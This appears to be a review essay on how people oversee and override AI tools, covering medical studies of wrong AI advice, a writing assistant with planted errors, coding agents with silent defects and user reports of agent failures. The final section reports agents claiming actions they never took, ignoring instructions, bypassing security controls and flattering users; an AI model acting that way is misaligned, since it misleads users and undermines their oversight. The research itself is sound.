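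Both groups of physicians were much less accurate after wrong advice, and the label made no significant difference. This supports the reply from Zwaan and colleagues, although a modest effect of the label is still possible, especially among the non-radiologists (*p* = 0.081). Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, so their study can't provide the other missing comparison, with physicians working unaided.

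The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. So a low opinion of AI may not protect a doctor from its mistakes. Individuals also differed widely. After wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right.

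Whether bad advice comes from a chatbot or a colleague matters for choosing a remedy, though a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much either way. A warning about AI may do little if doctors are vulnerable to suggestions in general. The timing of advice may also matter, as it seemed to in the flight-planning studies. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas a computer may present its answer first.

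Physicians can also accept a wrong recommendation without automation bias, because even a very good tool is sometimes wrong. In the trial of 58 physicians, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Giving such a model considerable weight would be reasonable, but would sometimes mean accepting a mistake. To show bias, researchers need to know how reliable the advice is and how reliable the physicians had reason to think it was.

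Rodman and Zwaan (2026) also argue for a different measure of success, which *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises as whether a person working with AI does better than a person reasoning alone. This measure would count the diagnoses a doctor gets right because of the AI as well as those they get wrong because of it. Planted errors would still be useful for showing which mistakes doctors miss.

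### Pathologists who moved towards the AI's estimate

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts made this estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone, then at least two weeks later judged the same images with an AI's estimates. In each session, they had limited time for half of the images.

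The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI than without it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since one form of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. In about 7% of AI-aided estimates, the AI was wrong and so was an expert who had been right without it. Rosbach and colleagues report similar rates of 6–11% from studies in other medical specialties.

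The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not the chance that an expert will follow wrong advice. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, and an expert working alone had judged three of those four correctly. Seven per cent of 20 images is 1.4, so the expert would have changed almost half of the three correct answers. The figure may also include changes unrelated to the AI. These estimates are known to vary widely, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how often experts would have changed their answers anyway.

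An expert can also move only part of the way towards the AI. Researchers call this anchoring when the first piece of information a person sees has too much influence on their judgement. They can measure the shift as

*w* = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate).

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, *w* is 10/20, or 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the revision moves the expert's estimate from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side.

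Using a statistical model of this kind of averaging, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. They interpret this as an anchoring bias, but averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, and they cite work suggesting that a weight of about 50% is generally a rational use of advice. A large shift toward the AI's estimate is a mistake only if the AI deserved less weight, for instance because the expert could see that it had miscounted the cells.

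Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. It did not make negative consultations more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who were more confident during the aided session relied on it more.

### An anaesthetic team in a crisis

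Counting right and wrong answers can miss changes in how clinicians reach them. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) studied 14 teams of one anaesthesiologist and one anaesthetic nurse in a full-scale simulation. The simulated patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetics. Half the teams had a prototype decision support system, and the researchers analysed videos of how the teams talked and worked.

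The system changed who took part in the diagnosis and how. Nurses had a stronger role, and teams that used the system made decisions in more similar ways. The system also caused friction between step-by-step analysis and the quick recognition that clinicians develop through experience.

Wolf and colleagues did not deliberately give teams wrong advice, so the study can't show whether these changes would help a team catch an error. A nurse with a stronger role might question a poor recommendation, or might give it more force by repeating it. If teams make decisions in more similar ways, fewer may overlook an important step, but more may make the same mistake when the system is wrong.

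### Intensive care doctors who rejected most unsafe advice

In a simulated intensive care room, doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice they received. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The room had a patient mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI, and chose again.

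Four of the six recommendations were safe, including the first. The two unsafe ones involved extreme doses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

The doctors were also asked whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically, and they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones. The study's summary says 92%, but that includes cases where a doctor did not stop the recommendation and asked for a senior or second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the other doctor would probably have rejected it, but they did not test this.

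Doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In this experiment, they would have made roughly 44 unneeded interventions and 63 needed ones. If only 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 276 unneeded interventions and 42 needed ones per 1,000 recommendations. Some of the unneeded interventions may reflect genuine disagreement, since the best doses for sepsis are uncertain and the doctors' own prescriptions varied widely.

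Asking doctors whether they would stop an automatic dose comes closer to testing whether they would take control than asking them for a diagnosis. But no drug was being given, and the doctors made only one treatment decision per patient, without time pressure. They did not have to notice a gradual change or take over an infusion partway through.

Eye tracking of 19 doctors showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but no more often at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not investigate further why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so many may have recognised an extreme recommendation without looking again.

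### Why the results differ

The studies use different measures, so their results can't be ranked by over-reliance. But the study conditions may explain why the intensive care doctors did comparatively well.

| Study | Participants | The wrong advice | What they could check it against | Result when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | Missed an unsafe prescription and warned about a safe drug | Built-in drug reference | 78% missed the unsafe prescription and 64% left out the safe drug |
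| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | Wrong diagnosis from a chest X-ray | X-ray and short case history | 28% of radiologists and 42% of the others were wrong on both cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong mammogram category | Mammogram | 20–46% of ratings were correct, depending on experience |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | Subtle errors in three of six written cases | Case description and conventional resources | Scores were 14 points lower over all six cases |
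| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | The AI's own counting errors | Tissue image | 7% of all aided estimates went from right to wrong |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors | Extreme drug or fluid doses | Simulated patient, charts, monitor and a senior opinion | Doctors would have stopped 83% |

The unsafe doses were probably the easiest errors to recognise. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper to the intensive care study, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses may have raised the share of them that doctors stopped.

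Gaube and colleagues provide better evidence that obvious errors are easier to reject, because the same physicians saw cases of varying difficulty. Wrong advice particularly harmed diagnosis on two X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers often overlook. On another X-ray, most physicians made the right diagnosis even after wrong advice.

When an error is subtle, a doctor's doubts may not be a reliable warning. The physicians in Gaube's study were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, which might prompt them to check again. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment with difficult eye cases in which clinicians became more confident after using a chatbot, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

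Expertise in the task generally helped. The most experienced mammogram readers resisted more of the wrong suggestions, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those further along in training were also much less susceptible, although the sample was small. An expert can judge the X-ray or the dose directly and may reject bad advice without knowing how the tool went wrong. The AI course in Qazi's trial taught physicians about the tool but could not give them diagnostic knowledge they lacked.

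The intensive care doctors could also ask for a senior or second opinion. They wanted one 57% of the time after seeing an unsafe recommendation, up from 40% before seeing any recommendation. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones. Counting these requests, junior doctors either stopped unsafe recommendations or referred them to someone else 94% of the time, about the same as senior doctors.

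Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

No patient could come to harm in any of the six studies in the table. Doctors treating real patients might check more carefully, but they also face interruptions, fatigue and less time. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of software that misread electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

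## Whether understanding the tool leads people to intervene

The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course on AI, but some still followed the chatbot's errors. This casts some doubt on the plausible assumption, common among safety engineers, that operators who understand a tool better will step in at better moments.

One way to test whether understanding a tool leads people to intervene is to measure the mental models they already have and check whether those with better ones intervene better. Researchers can find a link this way, but they can't show what causes it. A careful nurse may both read the manual and watch the monitor, and an operator who often overrides a tool may understand it better as a result.

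Other researchers try to change people's mental models, for example by giving a randomly chosen group a fuller explanation of the tool. If that group then behaves differently from the others, the explanation is the likely cause. But the explanation may have changed their behavior by tiring them or making the tool seem impressive, rather than by improving their understanding.

### Learning where a simulated AI fails

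The 2019 experiments by Bansal and colleagues with an AI called Marvin predate today's chatbots, but they are still useful because the researchers controlled exactly where the AI failed. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, and overriding Marvin always gave the right answer, so they could do well only by learning when to trust it.

The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and varied how simple the error boundary was. Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, in a simple version and on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles, in a more complex version. Workers earned less in the complex version, and they also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

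The researchers also varied how consistent the errors were. In the most consistent version, Marvin was always wrong about one kind of object and always right about the rest. In two others, it was wrong about that kind 85% or 70% of the time and always right about the rest. In these versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% as they played, although less consistent errors made Marvin harder to learn. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the problem objects and 15% of all the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

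These workers may have understood Marvin better than their choices suggest. On the other objects, accepting Marvin's verdict now paid an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, instead of 4. A worker who knew where most errors occurred but overrode everything to be safe would have lost only a cent, on average, on each of these objects. Workers would also have found it hard to learn that accepting was worthwhile, because Marvin's 85% accuracy was only slightly above the 80% needed to break even. Even after accepting 50 verdicts, a worker could not reliably tell whether the accuracy was 85% or 80%.

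The game can't fully separate understanding from intervention, because the researchers inferred workers' mental models from the same clicks that counted as overriding. It does show that people override a tool better when its errors are easy to learn. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless players. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to learn the pattern, so excluding them would make learning look easier than it was.

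### When an update moves the errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) deals with updates that conflict with what users have learned. An update is backward compatible to the extent that the new version is still correct in the cases where the old version was correct.

A worker who knew exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong could accept the other 80 and earn 320 cents. If an update then corrected 15 of the old errors but introduced 10 new ones among those 80, Marvin's accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, but a worker who carried on as before would earn only 120 cents (70 × 4 − 10 × 16). Bansal and colleagues report from their related experiments that a more accurate but incompatible update can make people and AI perform worse together.

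Researchers seem to have done little since then to compare different kinds of error boundary. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that few earlier studies had compared patterns of AI errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI to find which groups of cases it handles badly and tell users, so that users don't have to learn this from their own losses. Marvin's workers saw the result of every decision immediately, but a doctor may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until weeks later, if ever.

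### A writing assistant with planted mistakes

Rismani and colleagues tested whether it helps to know how a tool works. They gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job with an AI writing assistant. When a participant pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Participants could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions, or type instructions to steer them. The researchers set the assistant to put a grammatical or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

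Before writing, each participant watched one of two videos, chosen at random. The functional group's four-minute video explained how to use the assistant. The structural group's nine-minute video also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model generated suggestions and the software filtered them before displaying them.

The researchers expected the structural group to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes. The opposite happened.

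| | Functional group | Structural group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The structural group's finished letters also needed more corrections per word, as measured by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at about the same rates, and the researchers found no clear difference in the relevance, flow or tone of their letters.

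Both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes and avoided many of the faulty ones. If they had chosen at random, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have been faulty. So the structural group did not simply assume that the assistant was reliable. They may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar.

### Overtrust or chance?

Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the longer explanation led to overtrust by making the assistant seem more competent. The evidence for this is thin. The survey didn't ask directly about trust. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but that difference isn't statistically significant under the researchers' own stricter threshold for testing several ratings at once. They also came slightly closer to agreeing that the suggestions were free of errors (2.1 out of 5, against 1.7), but that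 difference wasn't significant either, and both groups clearly disagreed with the statement.

The result could also be partly due to chance. In a pilot with eight people, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted were faulty, against 11% in the structural group, the reverse of the main result. If the pilot had four people in each group, combining it with the main study of 48 people would give about 16% for the functional group and 21% for the structural group, a gap of five percentage points instead of eight. The pilot is too small to overturn the main result, but the reversal shows how much small groups can vary.

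The statistical tests also leave room for doubt. The researchers used a one-sided test for mistakes in the finished letters. Such a test is appropriate only for a difference in the direction chosen beforehand, and they had predicted the opposite. A two-sided test of their figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, which would still be significant if this were the only outcome tested, but it was one of more than a dozen. The tests of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

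The functional group also had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). Participants wrote about 60% of their letters themselves, so Grammarly's count included their own mistakes as well as the assistant's. When the researchers allowed for native language, the structural group still accepted more faulty suggestions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant on either measure. The nine-minute video may also have affected the results by making the people who watched it more tired.

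The study gives only weak evidence that understanding a tool makes people worse at overseeing it, but better evidence that this explanation did not produce the large improvement the researchers had expected.

A likely reason is that the explanation had little to do with the errors. The planted mistakes came from a second request, which told the language model to rewrite a suggestion so that it contained a mistake. Language models seldom make grammatical mistakes unprompted, so someone who understood them well would have had no particular reason to expect any. None of the seven questions covered when the assistant went wrong, so the structural group's better understanding of how the tool worked did not necessarily include where it failed.

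Knowing how a tool works should help operators more when that knowledge explains why the tool fails. Rismani and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to operate it. A driver who knows that the system follows the car ahead can guess that it may misbehave when its sensor loses that car on a bend.

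The writing study may also provide little evidence about experienced users. From 295 applicants, the researchers selected people who were at most slightly familiar with AI writing assistants and rated their own understanding of them as fair or worse. Choosing such people made it easier for a video to shape their mental models. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year has already seen many of its mistakes, so a short explanation might affect them less.

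### Monitoring the tool and monitoring oneself

When a tool's answer conflicts with their own, operators have to judge their reasoning as well as the tool's. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues studied how physicians do this. They asked 68 novices, many of them medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition.

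Each participant diagnosed one patient from a CT scan alone. For two more, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's recommendation, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers had told them that the AI was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants could have caught the error.

Among the first 47 novices, 77% were right without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first formed a correct view of the patient, but only 24 gave the correct diagnosis, so at least 12 abandoned a correct view.

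Jussupow and colleagues used participants' accounts to distinguish self-monitoring, in which physicians assess their own ability or reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which they assess the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, physicians responded in one of six ways.

| Response to disagreement | What the physician did | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Trusted their own ability and looked no further | Their first view was wrong |
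| Favouring the AI | Trusted the AI's ability and looked no further | The AI was wrong |
| Self-justification | Went back over the evidence for their own view | Their first view was wrong |
| Supporting the AI | Looked for evidence that the AI was right | The AI was wrong |
| Explaining away | Looked for a reason why the AI had made a mistake | Their first view was wrong |
| Active consideration | Examined both their own reasoning and the AI's | Seldom |

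One participant had noted several signs of COPD when the AI recommended "no COPD". He considered that he might be wrong but not that the AI might be. He settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that often accompanies COPD, because this diagnosis seemed to fit both the scan and the AI's advice.

Another participant rejected wrong advice because she thought one odd lung measurement had caused the AI's error. The measurements all pointed to the right diagnosis, and the researchers had chosen the advice themselves, so she made the right decision based on a mistaken idea of why the AI had failed. Physicians who dismissed the AI's advice with explanations like this were about as confident as those who had carefully considered both sides, which makes confidence a poor sign of whether someone has checked properly.

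A third participant diagnosed COPD from the scan and measurements, then saw that the AI disagreed. She recalled that she had deliberately reached her diagnosis without looking at the AI's advice. After seeing the disagreement, she re-examined the scan from top to bottom, considered what might support the AI, and kept her diagnosis.

Her recollection shows what self-monitoring can add. A physician who monitors only the AI asks why it might have given its answer, and can usually find a reason. Physicians who retrace their own steps can also work out how strong their evidence is and whether it is independent of the AI. Checking for independence matters because some novices formed their first impression from the AI's advice and then took the AI's agreement as confirmation. They never experienced a conflict, so they had no reason to check further.

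The study can't show that active consideration made physicians more accurate, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use it. They sorted physicians into patterns by what they said and decided, and some patterns guarantee an error when the AI is wrong. Anyone who "favours" its advice, for example, will also be wrong. More capable physicians may also have been more likely to consider both sides. The cases were clear-cut, so a careful second look would usually lead to the right answer, but it might not with an ambiguous scan.

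Experience had a clearer effect on the kinds of mistakes physicians made than on how often they made them. The radiologists relied more than the novices on patterns they recognised in the scan, and they ignored the AI more often, even when it was right. They were not significantly more accurate than the novices after wrong advice, although 12 people are too few to rule out a difference. A separate group of 21 novices, who saw the AI's advice only after the other information, also ignored it more often, but their accuracy did not clearly change.

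### Physicians who discounted an AI's result

Physicians in Denmark, by contrast, gave an AI's result too little weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary-care physicians short descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. A laboratory test can confirm a bacterial infection but takes days, so physicians often have to decide at once whether to prescribe antibiotics.

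For each of six patients, the physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again. The researchers told half the physicians that the result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar test, and the other half that it came from an AI that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result. They stated that the dipstick and the AI each detected 80% of infections (sensitivity) and gave a correct negative result for 60% of uninfected patients (specificity).

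The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but only 10.9 points after an AI result. Thirty-four percent of those shown the AI's results largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those shown dipstick results. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as ignoring the results if they moved their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients.

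A negative result from either source should have counted for more than a positive one. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.8/0.4), whereas a negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient (0.6/0.2). The researchers' estimates of how much weight physicians gave each result imply the following for a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection:

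| Result | Correct new estimate | Typical estimate after dipstick | Typical estimate after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians interpreted the dipstick almost perfectly and responded nearly correctly to positive AI results. They erred mostly when the AI's result was negative, which also affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

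Distrust of AI alone can't explain this, because the physicians who did use the AI's results gave positive ones as much weight as a positive dipstick, but gave too little weight to negative ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick of this kind helps to rule out an infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI. The physicians had the figures they needed to work one out but apparently didn't.

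### Counting the same evidence twice

The physicians then judged three more patients using results from both the AI and a dipstick, which always agreed. The researchers told half the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and the rest that it had not. A dipstick result that the AI has already used adds little or no information, so the first group should have changed their estimates less, by about 7.3 percentage points according to the researchers' calculation. But the two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount.

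For example, suppose a patient has a 20% chance of infection, and a positive AI result raises it to 33%. In one version of the experiment, the accompanying dipstick test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. A physician who treats a positive dipstick as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 1.4 and arrives at 41%. If the AI has already made full use of the dipstick result, the correct estimate is still 33%.

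Some of these patients had the same symptoms as a patient in the first part of the experiment. For these patients, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick beside the AI's positive result as when they saw the AI's result alone. They counted the dipstick twice even though every screen reminded them that the AI had already taken it into account. More than three-quarters of physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

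Huang and colleagues randomly assigned the source of the results and what physicians were told about the overlap, so the experiment can show that these affected physicians' estimates. They measured physicians' mental models but did not manipulate them. After the first six patients, they asked physicians what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Physicians who had used the AI were more likely to mention its accuracy or that it drew on more data than they had, while those who had ignored it were more likely to mention scepticism or a lack of transparency. These beliefs may have influenced their decisions, or the physicians may have offered them afterwards as justifications.

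The patients and the AI were also hypothetical, and the physicians never learned whether its predictions were right. In a 2026 radiology study that Huang and colleagues cite, radiologists who received feedback over time became more productive at reading lung scans with an AI and rejected its information less often. But fewer rejections are an improvement only if they still reject the information when it is wrong.

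### How one wrong model leads to both errors

One mistaken belief can make the same person trust a tool too much in some cases and too little in others. The Danish physicians responded as if the AI were a separate test whose positive and negative results were equally informative. A physician who believes this will rely too little on a negative AI result and too much on the combination of a positive AI result and a positive dipstick. Both errors make unnecessary antibiotics more likely.

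Suppose Marvin, in the Marvin game, fails on small circles, and a worker who has lost money on small red circles decides that it fails on small red objects. The worker will correctly override Marvin on small red circles, but will also override its correct advice about small red squares and accept its wrong advice about small blue circles.

If the objects can be small or large, red or blue, and circles or squares, there are eight kinds. With one object of each kind, a worker who understands Marvin perfectly overrides it on two and earns 24 cents from the other six. The mistaken worker also overrides it on two, but gains 20 cents from five of the others and loses 16 on the sixth, for a total of 4 cents. Telling this worker to trust Marvin more or less would not solve the problem, because they already override it the right number of times but don't know which objects to override it on.

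### Which knowledge helps

Knowing where a tool fails affects intervention most directly, because operators then know which cases to question. The Marvin experiments support this, but only for a game in which overriding always produced the right answer. Operators can learn where a tool fails for themselves only if its failures follow a fairly simple and consistent pattern that stays the same for long enough, and if they find out when the tool was wrong.

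Knowing how a tool works is useful when it helps people predict failures or interpret results. The writing assistant's video probably did neither. Most of the Danish physicians didn't adjust their estimates for the fact that the AI included the dipstick result, although it was clearly relevant. They did much better with the dipstick, for which they had a familiar rule. So operators may need to learn both how the tool works and how to use that knowledge.

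Operators also need to know how good their own judgement is. Suppose a tool is right in 60% of cases of a certain type. A physician who is right in 80% of them should usually override the tool when they disagree, while one who is right in 50% should usually follow it or ask a colleague, even though both physicians know the tool is weak on these cases. The think-aloud study suggests that checking their own reasoning helps physicians judge how accurate they are, but an experiment that randomly assigned some physicians to do this would be stronger evidence.

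## Chatbots and AI agents, which have no distinct modes

Operators can learn where a tool fails if its errors follow a simple, stable pattern, and they can take over cleanly if it has a manual mode. Chatbots and AI agents often lack both. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot to turn ward notes into a discharge letter. The letter is clear and accurate, except that it lists a drug at its old dose, which the ward changed the day before. The same request about another patient, or in slightly different words, might produce a perfect letter or one with three mistakes.

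The chatbot is less discrete than a blood pressure loop because its quality varies with the case and the wording, and because one output can be partly right. The doctor's possible responses also lie on a scale:

1. Ask for the whole letter again.
2. Point out the wrong dose and ask for a correction.
3. Ask only for a summary of the hospital stay, and write the medicines list by hand.
4. Keep the letter and correct the dose by hand.
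5. Close the chat and write the letter.

The first two are forms of persisting, the last is taking control, and the third and fourth mix the two. A doctor who corrects the dose by hand has taken over one line but still relies on the chatbot for the rest, so a researcher has no single moment of takeover to time.

Some of these tools have settings that resemble modes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, note that people who use agents often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. That setting controls when the agent asks for permission but doesn't affect the quality of its work, so a user can avoid mode confusion and still not know whether the agent's last edit was correct.

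Control can be graded in medical devices too. Felippe and colleagues argue that human involvement in vasopressor systems is a "graded architecture" rather than a choice between manual and autonomous. They recommend that a controller respond less strongly as the blood pressure signal becomes less reliable, and switch to a more conservative mode if the signal gets bad enough. They also want hospitals to decide beforehand who monitors the system and what should trigger a manual takeover. In such a system, engineers and hospitals define the intermediate grades before treatment starts, whereas the doctor with the discharge letter has to work them out during the task.

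### Predictable rules against better guesses

People can only form expectations about a tool if its behavior has some regularity they can learn. In *Magic Pen*, Desousa, Bradley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of switching a digital pen between drawing, highlighting and underlining. In the first, people chose the mode from a menu. In the second, the pen switched automatically by fixed rules based on its position relative to the text. In the third, a neural network predicted the mode from the pen's position, movement and pressure. Eighteen people annotated documents with all three.

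In tests on recorded strokes, the network chose the right mode about 89% of the time and the rules about 73%. But eight people liked the rules best, seven the menu and three the network. These differences in preference weren't statistically significant. People rated the menu most predictable and said the rules took less effort than the network. They also corrected or erased a smaller share of strokes with the rules than with the network.

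Desousa and colleagues suggest that people worked out the rules and adapted their drawing to them. Errors with the rules were concentrated in the practice phase and fell more afterwards than with the other two methods. If people could learn to avoid two-thirds of the rules' errors, the error rate would fall from 27% to 9%, slightly below the network's 11%. A less accurate tool can therefore be more useful if its users can predict its mistakes.

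The experiment is only weak evidence for this explanation. People reported adapting more to the rules than to the network, but the difference wasn't significant. The network had learned from people writing on tablets taped flat to a table, while participants used their own devices at whatever angle they liked. The network may therefore have made more mistakes in use than in testing, in which case people may have disliked its errors rather than its unpredictability.

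People could also fix a stroke drawn in the wrong mode by flicking the pen's eraser to change its mode instead of redrawing it. They did this 212 times and erased strokes 537 times. Some erasures removed people's own slips, but Desousa and colleagues found that people generally preferred to erase a stroke and redraw it. The flick required an empty part of the screen and sometimes erased other work, while redrawing was quick. People may therefore choose between retrying and correcting largely by which is less trouble.

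### Silent defects in an agent's code

When a tool's output is partly right, looking at it is not enough to notice a failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automated checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but had a silent defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

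Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Few of them had simply accepted the code, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
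| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted testing. The largest drop-off was between checking at all and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code left out refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal this, and asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily have revealed it either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A participant had to suspect that refunds might be a problem to think of that test.

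Skill at the task seemed to help more than experience with the tool. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but they must have spent part of that time fixing it.

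After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They did about as much extra checking as before, but more of it was relevant and they interpreted the results better. They may have learned what to look for from the feedback, or they may have improved with practice.

A visible failure seemed to make people wary only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust, but those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants caught about as many silent defects before seeing a visible failure as after.

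### The failures that agents' users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. The study found 6,623 accounts of such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from an agreed plan (11.5%) or reported actions it had not taken (10.3%).

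These shares reflect what people chose to post about, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories. The failures users rated as more severe tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, an agent bypassing a security control is severe and hard to notice, while excessive flattery is obvious and mostly harmless.

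Thirteen of 16 users had experienced the flattery, but only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing security controls. These figures may understate the difference between what happens and what people see, because users can report only the failures they noticed. The same problem affects the survey's finding that users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than other users did, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to handle the failure, but they also could report only failures they had noticed, and people who found agents intolerable had probably stopped using them and so weren't in the survey.

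Users also recalled their experiences poorly. Before reading the scenarios, only about half could describe a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, though most of those later asked about it had seen it. Interviewers may therefore learn much more about users' mental models if they give examples than if they only ask how the agent fails.

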